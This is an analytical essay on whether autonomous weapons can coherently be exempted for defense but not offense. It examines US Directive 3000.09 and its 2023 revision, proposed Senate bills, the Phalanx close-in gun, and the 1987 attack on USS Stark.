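# Autonomous weapons for defense but not for offense: does the distinction hold?

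## What the defensive exemption claims

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select targets and fire on them without further human intervention. Militaries have used such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down missiles, rockets and aircraft approaching a ship or a base. Governments, campaigners, AI companies and researchers disagree about whether to use them more widely. One recurring position is that a machine may take over the decision to fire for defense, but that autonomous attack should be banned or subject to much tighter rules. A rule or claim of this kind is a defensive exemption.

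### Who makes the claim

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave an intuitive version of the claim on a podcast in March 2026, which SecurityWeek reported in *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones on its own over a base where soldiers are asleep. He also described a scenario in which the United States has 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile and a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at. Michael thought an automatic response carried little risk because it would happen in space and against an object already on its way to hit someone.

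Michael was recounting a quarrel with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and refused to let the military use them in fully autonomous weapons. The two sides were closer on missile defense than the quarrel suggests. According to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), people familiar with the company's view said it had offered an exception for missile defense, and a spokesman said every draft of the contract would have allowed "missile defense and similar uses." People familiar with the administration said instead that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said officials should check with the company in the middle of an attack, which the spokesman called false. Michael objected to making exceptions case by case. He said Anthropic had granted one for the hypersonic missile and then another for a drone swarm, but he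 could not predict every case that would arise over the next twenty years.

Amodei's stated reason for the ban makes the exception harder to explain. Amodei wrote that frontier AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons," in a statement that Fortune quoted in *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). A model does not become more reliable because its target is a missile. The exception therefore needs a further premise, that mistakes in missile defense are rarer or do less harm, and Michael's remark about space is an attempt to supply one.

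The US government has had a written version of the exemption since 2012. Under the revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), some supervised weapons that protect bases, ships and vehicles do not need a senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass. The trade outlet DefenseScoop, in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), described the exempt weapons as "more defensive in nature." That description is only partly accurate, because the exemption also covers weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, for example by jamming a radar, which an air force may well do to clear the way for a bombing raid.

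In 2017, states discussing autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) took up "defensive versus offensive weapons" as one of the problems in deciding what a definition should cover, according to *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022). The paper compares twelve definitions from states and international organizations, some of which exclude existing defensive weapons without using the word "defensive". The Dutch definition covers only weapons whose attack nobody can stop after launch, which arguably leaves out a gun that its crew can switch off. Norway distinguishes autonomous weapons from "highly automatic" ones, which work within tight limits of space and time. A 2015 open letter signed by AI researchers made the distinction explicit by asking for a ban on "offensive" autonomous weapons.

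### Three classes of autonomy

The Department of Defense directive sorts weapons by how much they leave for a person to do. A semi-autonomous weapon system fires only on targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile belongs in this class even if nobody can recall it after launch, because a person chose its target. A specific group can be a single formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model.

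An autonomous weapon system engages targets that no person has selected. If its operator can stop an engagement, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. The directive requires that the operator be able to do so "before unacceptable levels of damage occur."

Much of the public debate uses different terms for the same subject. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) describe a human "in the loop" who decides on each target or group of targets, a human "on the loop" who watches and can halt the weapon, and a human "out of the loop" who can do neither. American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does, and the 2012 directive did not ban autonomous weapons, as another think tank, CSIS, explained in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but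 Confusion Remains Widespread*.

A weapon's class depends on how its operators are told to use it as well as on how it is built. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can recognize and track targets on their own, and Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop," but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. A military can therefore use a drone as a semi-autonomous weapon even if it has the capabilities that an autonomous one needs. The definitions may also change. The wording above dates from January 2023, and in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

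Defensive exemptions mostly concern operator-supervised weapons, which many countries own. In February 2015, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 such countries, including Australia, Bahrain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their examples of the weapons include the American Aegis and Patriot air and missile defense systems, the Dutch Goalkeeper gun, and launchers such as Russia's Arena that protect a vehicle by destroying incoming rockets. The number with a weapon in service may have been lower, because the paper describes 30 nations in one place as using such systems and in another as using or developing them. The count also dates from before cheap attack drones led armies to seek automatic defenses.

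Scharre and Horowitz both worked on American policy. Scharre led the Pentagon group that drafted the directive in 2012 and later wrote *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), a commentary on the revised text. Horowitz ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, according to CSIS. Their policy roles hardly matter for the list of countries, but they matter more for the argument attached to it, that a rule against weapons in wide use for decades "without significant concerns" almost certainly misses what is new about autonomy. That argument depends on the weapons' record, and American crews of both Aegis and Patriot have shot down aircraft by mistake.

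### Identification and permission to fire

Before anyone fires on an aircraft, someone or something has to judge whose it is. Identification friend or foe (IFF) helps by radio: a ship, aircraft or ground battery sends a coded signal, and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft automatically sends back the right reply. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a transponder can fail, or its crew can switch it off or load the wrong codes. Crews deciding whether to fire therefore combine IFF with other clues. Scharre and Horowitz describe a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see and must rely on radar, altitude, airspeed, IFF and a sense of the overall situation.

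Rules of engagement are the orders that tell forces when, where and against whom they may use force. A strict set might let a ship fire only after an aircraft has attacked it. A looser set might let it fire at any aircraft that ignores warnings and keeps approaching. People apply such rules with judgment, and can hold back when something looks odd. With an automatic weapon, someone has to turn part of the rules into settings in advance, such as the speed, height and heading that make an object a threat. The weapon then fires on any object that matches those settings.

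### Four meanings of "defensive"

The word "defensive" can describe the aim of a war, when one side is resisting aggression. It can describe the posture of a force that holds its ground or guards a border without advancing. It can also describe the function of an engagement, when force is used to stop an attack already under way, or the kind of target, when it is a missile or a drone rather than a person.

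In Michael's missile scenario all four hold at once, which is a large part of its appeal. Suppose instead that a navy is invading a neighboring country and one of its ships carries an automatic gun for destroying missiles in their last seconds of flight. The neighbor fires an anti-ship missile and the gun shoots it down. The war is aggressive and the fleet is advancing, but the shot stopped an attack under way and its target was unmanned. The gun also helps the invasion by keeping the ship afloat.

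Other weapons can also be defensive in one sense but not in another. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, which circles over a wide area until it finds a target of the right type, in this case a radar, and then dives into it. An invaded country could use it against the invader's radars.

| Case | Aim of the war | Posture of the force | Function of the engagement | Kind of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
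| Automatic gun on an invading ship destroys a missile | Offensive | Offensive | Defensive | Missile |
| Invaded country sends a Harpy after the invader's radars | Defensive | Either | Offensive | Radar, perhaps with a crew beside it |
| Sentry gun on a quiet border fires at an intruder | No war yet | Defensive | Defensive only if the intruder is attacking | Person |

Most people's moral intuitions about defense depend on the aim of the war. But that aim is a poor basis for a rule about weapons, since nearly every government at war says it is defending itself. The Department of Defense directive instead bases its exemption on function and target. It would cover the gun on the invading ship, as long as an operator supervised the gun. The ship would not need a crew, because a separate clause covers defending remotely piloted and autonomous vessels on operations.

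### Two conditions for a coherent exemption

Whichever meaning of "defensive" an exemption relies on, people must be able to tell whether a weapon fits it before they switch the weapon on, because that is when they hand over the decision. This is difficult when the meaning depends on function, because the weapon determines only after activation whether an approaching object is attacking. Beforehand, a commander can only know a substitute rule, for example that the gun will fire only on objects that approach the ship above a certain speed. The exemption is then only as reliable as that rule, and if the rule is too loose, a friendly jet may fit it.

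The property must also make delegation safer or better justified. Delegation is safer if it leads to fewer unintended engagements, the Department of Defense's term for the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. It is better justified if there is a stronger reason to accept the errors that remain.

The safety attributed to defensive autonomous weapons may come from something other than their defensive purpose. Scharre and Horowitz list features that change the risk of an autonomous weapon: whether it stays in one place, how large an area it covers, how cluttered its surroundings are, whether it targets objects or people, and how much it can destroy. An attacking weapon could score well on several of these. Michael's point about space concerns clutter, and would apply equally to a weapon that started the fight there. If such features account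 for all of the difference in risk, a rule could name them directly and leave out the word "defensive".

A supporter of the exemption can answer that the link is not a coincidence. An attack under way brings the target to the weapon, so the weapon can stay in place and watch a small area. An incoming missile also has a speed and heading that few other objects share. The supporter can also argue from necessity, because in the cases that Scharre and Horowitz describe, people have too little time to approve each shot and still defend themselves effectively. An attacker who chooses when to strike can seldom claim the same necessity.

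If a crew has too little time to approve a shot, however, it also has too little time to stop a wrong one. Scharre and Horowitz concede that operators may not be able to intervene before an inappropriate engagement, though they can shut the system down afterwards, so this kind of supervision mostly guards against further mistakes after the first.

### Five questions for any case

Five questions connect these conditions to an actual weapon or incident.

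1. What was the weapon protecting? The systems in the 2015 count guard bases and vehicles with people in them, and those lives weigh against the risk of error. An empty drone gives less reason to accept that risk.
2. What did it fire on, and was anyone aboard? The Department of Defense exemption speaks of "materiel targets," meaning objects as opposed to people. Scharre and Horowitz count aircraft among the objects, and most large aircraft have people inside.
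3. How much time was there? Ninety seconds may be enough for a person to approve a shot, and three seconds are not. A saturation attack, one with more weapons at once than human operators can handle one by one, cuts the time for each target further.
4. What did the humans do? They may have chosen the target, approved the machine's choice, watched, or been elsewhere. Approval can be worth little if the operator is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.
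5. Could the same system attack? If a new order or a software setting is enough to turn it to attack, then nobody can recognize it as defensive by inspecting it, and the exemption rests on the owner's stated intentions.

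## The United States rule and the bills that would make it law

Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons, also exempts weapons based on how the military says it intends to use them. The latest public version seems to be from January 2023. The White House ordered an update in June 2026 that was due in early September, but apparently no new text had appeared by early December.

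### What an exempt weapon skips

Paragraph 1.2.c of the directive generally requires two approvals for an autonomous weapon. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development begins. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman must approve it again before the military fields it. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

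Paragraph 1.2.d lists the weapons that skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that fire on materiel targets "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations with personnel or on platforms (ships, vehicles or aircraft) with people aboard
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that fire on materiel targets to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations
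- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets, such as jammers

A weapon exempt from senior approval must still go through the ordinary process for buying weapons, and most of the directive applies to it. Developers must test its hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Lawyers must review it under the law of war. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," the directive's central standard, which has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgment changes with the setting. Officials must also document why the weapon qualifies for an exemption, and commanders may not use it in ways the exemption doesn't cover without senior approval.

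The senior review therefore mostly adds high-ranking officials who check standards that apply anyway. Before development, they must also verify that the design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets," a requirement with no exact counterpart in the rules for every weapon. For an air defense weapon, the most likely non-targets are friendly and civilian aircraft, so the exemption removes this check from weapons that could well benefit from it. The law of war still requires the people who fire these weapons to protect civilians.

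The directive does not ban any autonomous weapon. With both approvals, the military could field one for use in attacks that selects people as targets and that no operator can stop. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. Legislative text collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory, which catalogs AI laws and proposals, requires the defense secretary to tell Congress about any such waiver within 30 days.

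American policy roughly lets certain kinds of autonomous defense go through the normal channels and requires approval from top officials for most other autonomous force, so "defense yes, offense no" misstates it. The normal channels also cover many attacks, since a homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen ship is semi-autonomous. Just Security reads the directive as meaning that the military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but adds that the Pentagon has never stated this directly. Outsiders have little means of checking. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to name weapons that had gone through the review or would do so.

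Oversight of exempt weapons depends entirely on how well the ordinary process works. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says a congressional watchdog found in October 2026 that Pentagon weapons and projects with AI do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The finding concerns AI projects in general, so it is weak evidence about air defenses, many of which predate the guidelines. But it does suggest that a written duty is a poor substitute for someone with the authority to refuse approval.

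### How the exemption grew between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's 2012 version had a narrower exemption. It allowed supervised autonomous weapons to engage targets, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets," for the static defense of manned installations and the onboard defense of manned platforms. The defense still had to be local and against a time-critical or saturation attack.

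The 2023 text kept the words "local defense" but added networked defense, so a weapon no longer has to be at the base or on the crewed ship it protects. This is militarily useful because one ship's radar can guide another ship's missile, and a base is safer if its defenders stop an attack some way off. However, the directive does not define "local" or set a maximum distance, and the flow chart meant to help officials decide whether a weapon needs the review omits the word.

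The change also weakens the argument that a defensive weapon is safer because it covers only a small area. A networked weapon may cover a large area with more friendly and civilian traffic, and it may have to engage an aircraft that could still be heading somewhere else.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels was added in 2023. Under the 2012 version, a turret protecting an uncrewed boat needed the senior review because the exemption covered only manned platforms. The new exemption is also looser than the one for protecting people, since it does not require the defense to be local, or the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. Read literally, it exempts a turret on an uncrewed boat from the review even if its operator had plenty of time to approve each shot.

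This is hard to justify as a way to save lives, since nobody is aboard. A navy could argue that an uncrewed boat needs automatic defenses more than a crewed one does, because its operator may be far away on a poor radio link and an enemy could otherwise easily destroy or capture it. That is a good reason to want the turret but not a reason to expect fewer mistakes from it, and a poor link makes supervision worse. Navies can also send uncrewed boats into waters too dangerous for a crew, where the turret's defensive shots help the boat advance.

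The 2023 text also tightened one requirement and loosened the wording of two others. The 2012 text required weapons to complete engagements within the time their commanders intended, and the 2023 text added that they must also stay within the intended geographic area. The 2023 text no longer says that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must be incapable of choosing new targets after losing contact with their operators, although a drone designed to do so would count as autonomous and need the review. Under the 2012 text, an urgent waiver could not set aside the reviewers' duty to ensure a legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such limit, but a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews for all these weapons.

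A Pentagon official, quoted in a release on the website of DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology program, called the revision "a clarification, not a major change." Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change from 2012. It credited the department with being serious about having policies and processes in place, but judged the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns that autonomous weapons raise. Advocates and experts who spoke to the trade outlet Breaking Defense welcomed the added clarity. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and a working group to advise on reviews, but it imposed no major new limits.

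Most of the directive can fairly be called "a clarification," but the defensive exemption changes the rule. The turret on the uncrewed boat used to need approval from three senior officials, twice, and now it doesn't need their approval at all.

### Gillibrand's bill

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, introduced a much stricter bill on June 2, 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would forbid the Department of Defense from developing, buying, fielding or using autonomous weapon systems, with exceptions, most of them copied from the directive. The exception for local defense of crewed platforms and of installations with personnel matches the directive almost word for word.

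The bill would exempt defensive weapons from a ban but not from senior review, which the directive lets them skip. An official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve every kind of autonomous weapon in writing before operational deployment, including operator-supervised ones.

Thirty days before fielding a weapon, the secretary of defense would also have to certify to Congress that it fits an exception and meets a list of conditions. Most of the conditions repeat the directive's own standards on testing, legal review, human judgment and the ability to stop an engagement. The certification would have to name the exception and describe the weapon's targets, where and when it may operate, and the procedure for supervising it. Congress would learn much of what Pentagon officials declined to tell DefenseScoop, though perhaps in classified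 form.

Read literally, these conditions apply very broadly. The bill lists semi-autonomous weapons among its exceptions, so an ordinary new homing missile would need a certificate. Because the ban also covers use, automatic guns that have been on ships for decades, such as the navy's Phalanx, would need certificates too.

The bill defines two terms that the directive's glossary leaves undefined. "Local defense" means defending either "a specifically defined geographic defensive area" or a high-value physical asset, for a defined period approved for that weapon. A "materiel target" is a weapon, munition, military vehicle, vessel or aircraft, unmanned system or other military object, and never an individual. The time limit would prevent a commander from leaving a weapon on indefinitely. The geographic limit may be less restrictive, because an area can be specifically defined and still be huge,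 although the bill equates local defense with "point defense," which suggests a small area.

In her bill, Gillibrand replaced the exception for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels with one that reads only "Interception of surface-to-air missiles." This covers the defense of aircraft in flight, including bombers on their way to a target. Shooting down such a missile is defensive in the narrowest sense, but it can be a necessary part of an air offensive. The exception also does not mention an operator, local defense or a crew to protect. The wording may be a drafting error for interception *by* surface-to-air missiles, which would cover ground-based air defense and make the exception even broader.

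For anything else, the Pentagon could ask Congress for permission. The request would have to explain why semi-autonomous weapons cannot do the job and how the design guards against unintended escalation, including "flash wars," in which automated forces trigger each other faster than people can react. Congress would then have to enact a joint resolution naming the weapon and its missions, and the permission would lapse after three years. Even this bill would therefore let the Pentagon field an autonomous weapon for attack if Congress, rather than three officials, approved it.

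### Four weapons under three texts

Four examples show what effect the differences in wording have. In each, an operator watches the weapon and can stop it, but does not choose its targets.

1. A gun on a crewed warship destroys incoming missiles.
2. A turret on an uncrewed patrol boat fires on drones and small craft that attack the boat.
3. A missile battery 50 kilometers from an air base receives radar data over a network and shoots down missiles and aircraft attacking the base.
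4. A sentry gun at the fence of a base detects and shoots people who try to cross.

| Weapon | 2012 directive | 2023 directive | Gillibrand's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun on a crewed ship | No senior review | No senior review | Allowed with senior approval and a certificate to Congress |
| Turret on an uncrewed boat | Senior review | No senior review | Banned unless Congress authorizes it |
| Networked battery far from its base | Unclear, because the text does not say how near "local" is | No senior review | Allowed with senior approval and a certificate, if the approved area and period cover it |
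| Sentry gun that shoots people | Senior review | Senior review | Banned unless Congress authorizes it |

The ship's gun is the easy case under every text because it protects a crew, its targets are unmanned, and the attack leaves only seconds to respond.

The texts differ most on the turret. Its owners could escape the bill's ban by having an operator select each target, which would make the turret semi-autonomous. They might also keep the boat close to a crewed ship and argue that the turret is part of that ship's networked defense. The 2023 directive requires neither step as long as the turret fires only on materiel. A small attacking craft may well have people in it, in which case the directive's treatment of the turret depends on whether "materiel" includes occupied craft.

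Much depends on what the distant battery's operators set it to treat as an attack. A ballistic missile falling toward the base is clearly an attack, but an aircraft 100 kilometers away that has just turned toward the base may be an attacker, a friendly jet coming home or an airliner changing course. The 2023 directive exempts the battery in all these cases, because the exemption depends on the attacks the battery is meant to intercept, not on how certain anyone is that an attack is under way.

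The sentry gun is the most defensive of the four, since it never moves and guards ground that its owner already holds. Yet all three texts treat it strictly, while the 2023 directive is lenient with a ship's turret even if the ship is sailing toward the enemy. These rules depend more on the kind of target than on whether the purpose is defensive. Human control also matters. If a guard approves each shot, the sentry gun becomes semi-autonomous and does not need the directive's senior review. The directive does not apply to mines, even though a mine at the same fence could kill the same intruder.

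### Whether a crewed aircraft is a "materiel target"

What the local-defense exemptions permit depends on the meaning of "materiel," which the directive leaves to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. Most air defense weapons can shoot down aircraft as well as missiles. If crewed aircraft did not count as materiel, an air defense weapon would need the senior review for any autonomous mode for engaging aircraft.

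The better reading is that a crewed aircraft counts as a materiel target. The 2012 text ruled out "selecting humans as targets," which most naturally describes a weapon that picks out a person rather than an aircraft with a person inside. Scharre and Horowitz classed aircraft as objects when they discussed the weapons the exemption was written for. Gillibrand's bill lists "military aircraft" and "unmanned system" as separate kinds of materiel target, and the first entry would add little if it excluded crewed aircraft.

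Oddly, a sentry gun that might kill one intruder needs the approval of three senior officials, but a missile battery that might kill a bomber's whole crew, or mistake an airliner for a bomber, does not. A supporter of the rule could answer that a missile battery's targets are easier to recognize than people are. Radar can measure an aircraft's speed, height and heading, and IFF can often confirm that it is friendly, whereas a sensor can hardly tell whether a person at a fence is a soldier, a child or someone trying to surrender. That answer has some force, but it is much stronger for missiles than for aircraft, because few harmless objects fly like a missile, while many harmless aircraft fly much like a military one.

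The word "military" in the bill's definition would not prevent such a mistake. The exception depends on what the Pentagon uses the weapon to select and engage, and a crew that shoots down an airliner in error was still using its weapon against military aircraft. A friendly fighter is a military aircraft, so the definition covers it.

A narrower rule, which neither the Pentagon nor Gillibrand chose, could limit the exemption to uncrewed targets and require a person to approve any shot at an aircraft that might have people aboard. This would weaken the defense when several attack aircraft arrive together or one appears suddenly at low altitude. But most aircraft are slower than most missiles, so a person would more often have time to decide.

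### Slotkin's bill

The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, has no defensive exception of its own. It would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI for lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision." All other uses of AI in autonomous weapons would have to follow the directive of January 25, 2023. The directive's defensive exemptions would therefore still apply to those uses, but they would not excuse a lethal weapon from the bill's standard of judgment and supervision.

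The defense secretary could waive these limits for one weapon for up to a year at a time, and could not delegate the decision. The secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver and that the weapon is no more likely to produce "a result inconsistent with commander intent" than trained human operators doing the equivalent job in equivalent conditions, based on the operators' documented error rate. Congress would have to receive notice and the test results within five days.

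This approach measures safety directly instead of inferring it from a weapon's purpose. It would often favor the same weapons as a defensive exemption, because people perform worst when they have the least time. It would also allow an attacking drone that made fewer mistakes than a pilot, if the circumstances were extraordinary enough. Someone who cares only about errors should prefer this approach, but it doesn't account for the view that defenders have a stronger claim to take risks.

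The comparison would be hard to carry out. A single rate of results "inconsistent with commander intent" can combine missiles let through with friendly aircraft shot down, which are very different failures. In a saturation attack, human crews would let many missiles through, so a machine could have a lower overall rate than theirs while shooting down more friendly aircraft. The bill would be stronger if it compared the two kinds of error separately.

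The second difficulty is that rare errors take many trials to measure. Suppose that trained crews fire on the wrong object once in 1,000 engagements. A machine with the same error rate would have about a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 engagements without a mistake (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). Testers who wanted 95 percent confidence that the machine was no worse would therefore need around 3,000 realistic trials with no errors. The bill sets no confidence level, so a secretary could certify a weapon on much weaker evidence. Reliable figures for human crews in combat would also be scarce, because such engagements are rare and conditions differ each time.

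### The Senate's draft and the overdue update

A third text has advanced further in Congress than either bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense authorization act on June 10, 2026, and included a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association, the framework largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text. The draft generally endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

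The draft would write the directive's review process into law, presumably along with its exemptions. It would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. If that applied to every autonomous weapon, it would rule out weapons that nobody can stop once they are active, which the directive allows. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that the systems work against adaptive enemies, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funds by two thirds. A new repository would collect records of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, the kind of evidence needed for Slotkin's comparison.

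In July 2026 this was still a committee draft. It could become law only if both houses of Congress passed the same text and the president signed it, and Congress could still change or remove the provisions on autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon may change the directive before Congress acts. The White House memorandum ordered both the overdue update and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* pointed out that the yearly review put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and for making AI reliable and controllable, but it gives no instruction about defensive or offensive weapons. Meanwhile, the department is organizing for wider use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the fall of 2026, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines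 for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The defensive exemption matters because other autonomous weapons face a demanding review. If a new version of the Pentagon's directive made that review quick or optional, offensive weapons would get nearly the same treatment as defensive ones, even if the exemption's wording stayed the same. Slotkin's bill would limit this risk because it refers to the 2023 directive by date, so the Pentagon could not change the legal standard by issuing a new version.

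## Close-in weapon systems

Close-in weapon systems, the automatic guns that protect crewed warships from missiles, are the strongest case for the defensive exemption. The best known is Phalanx, a six-barreled 20-millimeter gun that first went to sea in 1980 aboard the carrier USS America, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The naval reference site NavWeaps lists it aboard every class of US Navy ship and in the navies of 23 allied countries.

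### How Phalanx finds and destroys a missile

Phalanx has its own search and tracking radars, so it does not depend on the ship's main radar to find a target. In automatic mode it goes through the whole sequence without human help:

1. The search radar scans around the ship for moving objects.
2. The computer measures each object's range, speed and heading. It drops any object that is moving away, that is slower or faster than preset limits, or that could not turn sharply enough to hit the ship.
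3. The tracking radar locks on to one of the remaining objects, and the gun swings around to follow it.
4. Once the target is close enough, the gun fires. Early models fire 50 rounds a second and later ones 75.
5. The radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target. The computer measures how far the rounds are missing by and shifts the aim to close the gap, a method known as closed-loop spotting.
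6. The gun stops when the target vanishes from the radar, or when it breaks up and abruptly changes speed and direction. The computer then moves on to the next threat.

Phalanx apparently makes no IFF check at any of these steps, so a friendly jet flying low and fast toward the ship could pass them all. The gun can also aim at civilian aircraft. The War Zone's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737* describes a video in which a Phalanx on an amphibious ship points its barrels at a passing airliner while sailors jokingly tell it "no," and then lowers them. The gun did not fire, and it may not have been in a mode that allowed firing.

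The crew influences the gun mainly before an engagement, when it chooses the mode and can adjust the speed limits. In manual mode, the gun finds and tracks a threat and recommends firing, but an operator has to fire it. An operator at a control panel can switch the gun out of automatic mode, but must first notice that something is wrong. A later model fires 75 rounds per second until the operator intervenes.

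A newer version, Block 1B, has an infrared camera and control stations that let operators identify a target by sight before firing, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX. The camera helps mainly with slower targets. The US Navy fact file on Phalanx says it engages missiles and aircraft automatically, but has a "man-in-the-loop" system for speedboats, helicopters and small aircraft. A person therefore decides when there is more time and more doubt, though Phalanx still engages larger aircraft automatically.

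### The time budget

The earth's curvature hides a low-flying missile until it is fairly close. A radar can first detect it at roughly 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometers, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in meters. For a radar 15 meters above the water and a missile flying at 5 meters, this is 4.12 × (3.87 + 2.24), or about 25 kilometers.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
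|---|---|---|
| Time from first possible detection to impact | 84 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Time to cover the last 1.5 km | 5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Distance covered while an operator takes 2 seconds to approve a shot | 600 m | 1,800 m |

The top row is a best case, since a radar may not distinguish a small missile from the waves as soon as it rises above the horizon. The crew also needs some of that time for its longer-range weapons. If the system prompts the operator to fire when the missile is 1.5 kilometers away, taking two seconds to agree uses up 40 percent of the time left against the slower missile, and the faster one hits before the two seconds are over.

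These figures strongly support letting the gun fire by itself at that point, but not leaving it in automatic mode all day. A crew that detects the missile near the horizon can judge that an attack is under way, switch the gun to automatic for that attack, and switch it back afterwards. The crew of the battleship USS Missouri did something similar under Iraqi missile attack in 1991, switching the ship's four Phalanx guns from stand-by to automatic engagement, though the guns never fired, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*.

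This arrangement fails if nobody notices the missile in time. If the crew first detects a missile at 5 kilometers, they have 17 seconds at the slower speed and under 6 at the faster one. The arrangement may also fail in a saturation attack. The early magazine held 989 rounds and the later one 1,550, each enough for about 20 seconds of continuous fire, so a single gun can deal with only a few missiles before it needs reloading.

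### USS Stark and USS Gravely

On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The frigate's Phalanx gun never fired, both missiles hit, and 37 of the crew died. Iraq was at war with Iran, and its pilot had supposedly mistaken the Stark for an Iranian ship.

The US Navy (2018) has released many factual findings from its 1987 investigation, but not the investigators' opinions. The crew had been tracking the fighter on radar for several minutes when it turned toward the ship at about 9:05 p.m., 32.5 nautical miles (60 kilometers) away. At first, nobody in the combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship, noticed the turn. The pilot fired the first missile at about 9:07. The officer in charge of the ship's weapons then saw the course change on radar and had a sailor radio two warnings to the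 aircraft. The first missile struck at about 9:09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later.

Phalanx stayed in stand-by throughout the attack, so it could not fire even with an operator's approval. Its operator had gone to the toilet almost 20 minutes earlier, and his post was still empty. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* says the crew did not put the gun in stand-by until about 9:08.

The ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, gave a somewhat different account. He said the gun was in manual mode and he could not switch it to automatic in time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. The investigation is the better source on this point because it drew on testimony from the crew members on watch, while Brindel was in his cabin when the missiles were launched. The crew normally avoided automatic mode because, Brindel told reporters,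 the gun might then shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*.

The Stark therefore shows the risk of keeping a gun out of automatic mode, but automatic mode might not have saved the ship. The missiles came in over the port bow, and the crew never turned the ship so that Phalanx could fire, as the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* noted. A badly connected wire had also made the gun fail one of its tests intermittently, and the crew had not fired it since March 22. The crew did have permission to defend itself. Its rules of engagement stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

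About two minutes passed between the first launch and the first hit, enough time to start turning the ship and switch on the gun. The crew lost that time because the officer in charge of the weapons had assumed that the fighter would fly past harmlessly. A gun in automatic mode does not depend on an officer recognizing the threat or an operator being at his post. This advantage of delegation is greatest when the crew does not expect an attack, which is also when most approaching aircraft are harmless.

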